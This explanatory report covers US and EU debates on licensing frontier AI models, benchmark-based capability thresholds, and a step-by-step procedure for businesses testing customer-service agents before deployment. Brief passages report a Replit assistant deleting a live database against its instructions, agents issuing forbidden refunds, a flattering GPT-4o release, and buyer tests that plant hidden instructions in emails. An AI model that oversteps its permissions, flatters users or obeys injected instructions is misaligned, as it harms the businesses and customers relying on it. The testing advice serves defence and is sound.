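David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, is the best-known opponent. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes remarks he made in August, in which he called an earlier version of the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued that models would wait for approval, as drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win. He also said the system would end in regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies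 it oversees.

In September he made a different argument, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He said Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they have good reason to, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits and because customers already avoid unpredictable models.

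Sacks is right that a queue has a drawback. A delay would have kept Carbon from some of the people who could use it to repair software, unless the law allowed early access for defenders. His second argument is weaker. Two careful leaders can't restrain a third company, and FAR.AI's tests showed how weak another developer's safeguards can be. Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeded the company's value. But an American law wouldn't restrain Chinese developers either, some of whom publish their models' weights.

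Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Sacks says that METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint about METR's funding. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News, though they give it access and free use of their models. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Payment on that scale seems a more obvious conflict of interest than shared acquaintances, and a company that hires its own evaluator can decline to renew the contract. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators instead, which would help with both problems.

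The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is a middle course. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess companies, and could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, notes that ongoing assessment would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. That largely answers the fear that start-ups would face the same examination as Anthropic. The remaining concern there is that a shortage of licensed assessors could hold up a release as surely as a ban. Congressman Josh Gottheimer instead wants the government itself to review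 the most advanced models.

Others think that these proposals would do too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. As thezvi summarises his complaint, the draft would override significant parts of state law while making it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. If so, a company could be freed from its obligations in California.

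President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He expects narrower measures to have a better chance, including mandatory incident reports and protection for employees who disclose risks.

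## How to use rankings when deciding on release and use

Rankings can help developers and regulators choose which models to test more thoroughly, and they can help buyers cut a list of hundreds of models to a handful. However, a high rank is not a reason to release a model.

### A jump in rank as a reason to test

Testing a model for dangerous skills is expensive, partly because it takes specialists such as biologists and security experts. General benchmarks are cheap and developers run them anyway, so it makes sense to use them to decide when to run the expensive tests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes first giving every general-purpose model a capability test, with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a set threshold would then go through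 targeted tests on hazards such as cyberattacks and weapons, as would any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, whatever its score.

A jump in a model's score is a reason to test it, but an ordinary score doesn't justify skipping tests, because a model well below the leaders may still be good at one dangerous thing. It also matters which ranking the jump appears in. A model can rise in an arena because its developer made it friendlier, whereas a jump on long software tasks more likely means it has also become better at hacking.

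A developer should test after any rise in a model's score larger than the margin of error, even if the model isn't in first place. Responding to a false alarm takes a few days of testers' time, while missing a real problem could do far more harm. The developer also shouldn't wait for a public ranking, since people may already be using the model by then. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to run light evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of computation or a stage of development. A jump on an internal benchmark would be a sensible trigger to add.

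### Benchmark results and Annex XIII

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if the computation used to train it exceeds a set threshold.

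Vanschoren notes that benchmarks and evaluations are among those criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page lists others, including the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and tools. A high score can therefore help bring a cheaply trained model under the extra duties, but no score or rank does so automatically. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting.

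Developers can also use benchmark results to argue that a model should be exempt from regulatory obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer whose model is above the computation threshold argue that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission asks the developer to include actual or forecast benchmark scores. It won't exempt a highly capable model because of its safeguards, since capability determines who has to provide evidence of safety and safeguards are part of that evidence.

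A regulator that wants to use benchmarks this way needs a single number and a threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a weighted sum and work it out for four tests:

score = 3.27 × graduate-level science + 2.60 × general knowledge + 2.30 × competition mathematics + 1.98 × short programs − 5.25

The tests, in that order, are GPQA-diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, and each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The weights come from a principal component analysis of more than 30 models. The threshold in the example is 0.99, the score of GPT-4o. A model with results of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 would score 1.37 and count as highly capable. Evaluators can save money by skipping the other tests if a model gets less than 0.65 on the general knowledge test.

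Developers normally want high scores, but if scoring above a threshold brings legal duties, they have a reason to do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that a low score would put off customers, and that if a regulator gets a much higher score using the developer's stated method, the regulator's score should count. The second argument is stronger, because a developer just above the threshold could lose a few points without losing many customers.

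The tests also become outdated quickly, so the study recommends reviewing them every six months. Its full list of tests included part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using the following February.

The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve, which keeps the extra duties on the leading developers. But a model that can help with a cyberattack does not become less dangerous when better models overtake it, so a regulator also needs fixed limits for particular dangerous skills.

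### Comparison with models already available

The availability of a similar model can justify skipping duplicate tests, and can sometimes justify releasing a new model, if the two are alike in the ways that matter for the harm in question. Equal arena scores don't show that they are, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in hacking skill or in how well their safeguards hold. A model that its developer can withdraw is also a poor comparison for one whose weights anyone can download and keep.

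The Code of Practice has a stricter version of the argument. For a given risk, a developer may call a new model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

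Here, unlike on a leaderboard, a lower score helps the developer. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that can show its model is similarly safe does not have to bring in independent evaluators.

If a company judges each new model's risk against the previous model's, the risk it accepts can gradually rise. Suppose it may release a model up to 10% riskier than the last one, and each model then becomes the standard for the next. After ten releases, the risk could be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10% for any single release.

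The Code limits this in two ways. Developers must leave a safety margin for measurement errors. They can use a model as a reference only if it came onto the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or if it has had its own full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the Commission's AI Office. But the definition of a reference model does not mention outside evaluators, so each model in a series could qualify by comparison with the one before, even if only the first had outside scrutiny. To prevent this, a developer could compare every new model with one fixed reference as well as with the previous model, and keep an absolute limit that no comparison can raise.

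### What accuracy leaves out

Buyers mostly see a model's average success rate, which omits much of what they need to know about an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general research questions and airline customer service. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were.

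| Quality | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | Low for all models; smaller ones often did as well as larger ones, or better |
| Robustness | It copes with faults, new formats and rewording | Mostly good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Its confidence is a guide to whether it is right | Recent models' confidence is closer to their success rate, but on research questions they are no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones |
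| Safety | It rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Accuracy rose substantially over the roughly two years in which the models came out, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on research questions.

The measure of consistency shows how much an average can hide. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then:

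consistency on that task = (2p − 1)^2

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of runs but differ widely in consistency. If one solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, its average consistency is 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but it would have to check everything the second one did. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the second agent's measured consistency to about 0.23 on average, so even the low figures in the study may overstate how consistent the agents are.

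Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On Princeton's airline leaderboard, an agent with 72.3% accuracy complied with the rules in 86% of runs, while one with 59.2% accuracy complied in 92%. With about 130 runs each, the difference in compliance could be due to chance, but these results give a buyer no reason to assume that the more accurate agent breaks fewer rules.

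The study used only 26 airline tasks, because others had contained errors, and one harness for each benchmark. An AI judge decided which rules the agents had broken, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Because of these limits, the study is more useful to buyers for deciding what to measure than for choosing a model.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to real work, with stricter minimums if nobody reviews its output. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but it should not work alone. They also warn that a good reliability score could be used to justify deploying an agent too early, even though an agent can pursue the wrong goal with perfect consistency.

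### A procedure for buyers

Suppose a mail-order company wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Shortlist by ranking.** The company picks three or four models from the category and language closest to its own work, treats those with overlapping margins as equal, and includes a cheap one. Arena said in August 2026 that a single agent leaderboard based only on performance was "no longer sufficient", and added task categories and costs. Both help with this step, though neither shows how much damage an agent might do.
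2. **Test on the company's own tasks, in the real configuration.** Staff collect 200 past requests for which they know the right outcome. Each model handles them with the harness, tools, instructions and spending limit that it would have at work. Staff repeat some requests and reword others. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so a lead of two points shouldn't decide anything.
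3. **Test safety and permissions.** On a copy of the customer database, someone asks for refunds that the policy forbids, hides instructions in a customer's email, and makes a tool fail halfway through a job. The company then removes any access that the agent doesn't need. A written instruction is no substitute for a technical limit. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. If refunds above $50 need approval, the payment software should enforce that.
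4. **Start with limited access.** At first the agent drafts replies and staff send them. Later it issues small refunds alone. Its access grows only while errors stay below a limit that the company set beforehand.
5. **Monitor.** The company logs every action, and staff check a random sample as well as the complaints, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. They also count the forbidden actions that technical limits blocked. These are more common than real incidents, so they give earlier warning.
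6. **Repeat after each model update.** A new harness, tool or set of instructions is also a reason to repeat steps 2 and 3. The company should ask its supplier for a fixed version and notice of changes, and keep the old version available in case the new one does worse. It can't rely on the supplier's own tests, which did not stop OpenAI from releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Choosing between two models

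Suppose that two models remain after these tests, and that all the following numbers are invented. Model A does better work than model B, worth an extra $0.50 per task. But A causes an incident that costs $1,000, such as sending one customer's details and refund to another, in 0.20% of tasks. B does so in 0.05%. The rule for choosing is:

A is better if extra value per task > extra incident rate × cost of an incident

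A's incident rate is 0.15 percentage points higher, so its extra expected loss is 0.0015 × $1,000 = $1.50 per task. B is better by $1.00 per task, or $10,000 a month if the company handles 10,000 tasks a month. A becomes the better choice if an incident costs less than $0.50 / 0.0015, or about $333.

| Cost of one incident | A's extra expected loss per task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.15 | A, by $0.35 |
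| $333 | $0.50 | Equal |
| $1,000 | $1.50 | B, by $1.00 |
| $10,000 | $15.00 | B, by $14.50 |

A safeguard can change which model is the better choice. Suppose an automatic check costs $0.10 per task and stops 80% of incidents for either model. A's incident rate falls to 0.04% and B's to 0.01%. A's extra expected loss is then $0.30 per task, which is less than the extra value of its work. With the check, A is $0.20 per task better than B with the check and $0.50 better than B without it.

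Incident rates are hard to measure. The company would have to observe each model on roughly 9,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.20% and 0.05%. If a model completed 1,000 tasks without an incident, its rate could still be 0.3%, an expected loss of $3 per task. Until it has better data, the company should do the calculation with the highest rate that fits its results and check whether it would still choose the same model.

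The cost of an incident should include what customers lose as well as what the company pays. If an incident could kill someone or bankrupt the company, the company should not rely on an average. It should first set a limit on the risk and rule out any model that exceeds it, and only then compare the value of the remaining models.

### What a ranking should publish

Readers can use a ranking in these ways only if they know what its publisher tested. The publisher should provide at least the following information with the ranking.

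| Information | What it should include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Release date, settings and active safeguards | Meta's high arena score for Llama 4 came from a version that people couldn't download |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, number of attempts, limits on time and money | The same model can score very differently in another harness, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 |
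| Interval | Margin of error and number of votes, tasks and runs | A lead of a few points may be chance |
| Prompt mix | Shares of languages, subjects and levels of difficulty | A model that does well in English may do badly in Arabic |
| Untested risks | Harms, users and conditions that the test did not cover | Readers may otherwise assume that the model passed |

Publishers can do all of this while keeping their test questions private. For example, a publisher can report that 15% of its prompts are in Russian without showing any of them.

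Hobbhahn and colleagues give a good example of the detail needed. For the graduate-level science test, they specify that the model should reason step by step without worked examples, at a fixed randomness setting, and that the score should be averaged over three full runs. With less precise instructions, two honest testers could get different scores for the same model.

A list of untested risks is probably the least common of these, and it would take very little effort to write. The European Commission's Code suggests that developers document how their test conditions differ from the real world. Publishers of rankings could do the same, for example by stating that no test involved real customers, hidden instructions in emails, or sessions longer than an hour.

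### Small organisations

A small charity or shop may not be able to afford all this, and may have only a leaderboard to go on. That is enough for some jobs. If a florist uses a model to draft a newsletter and reads it before sending it, the worst likely result is a bad draft, so she can pick a cheap model near the top of a ranking.

Small organisations also usually have less to lose from a slightly worse choice. With the invented numbers above, choosing A instead of B costs $10,000 a month at 10,000 tasks but $100 at 100 tasks, so three days of testing would pay for itself much sooner at the higher volume. This reasoning fails if a single incident, such as a leak of clients' medical records, could ruin the organisation.

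A basic test doesn't have to cost much. As a rule of thumb for developers, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. A charity that tries 50 of its own past cases on two models should usually spend far less, and its staff already know the right answers. This test is too small to measure rare incidents, but it can reveal that an agent often misunderstands the work.

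Organisations with similar needs can share the cost of testing. Vanschoren recommends shared testing facilities and free, open tests for AI developers, and a trade association could arrange the same for dental practices that use one booking system, for example. Published safety leaderboards also help, although they don't cover a practice's own tools and permissions.

The easiest precaution is to give the agent less access. An agent that can read the diary but not change it can't cancel anyone's appointment, however badly it scores on consistency. A person can also review the agent's work, which takes little time when there are only a few tasks a day. An organisation that can neither test an agent that handles money nor check its payments should leave that job with its staff for now.
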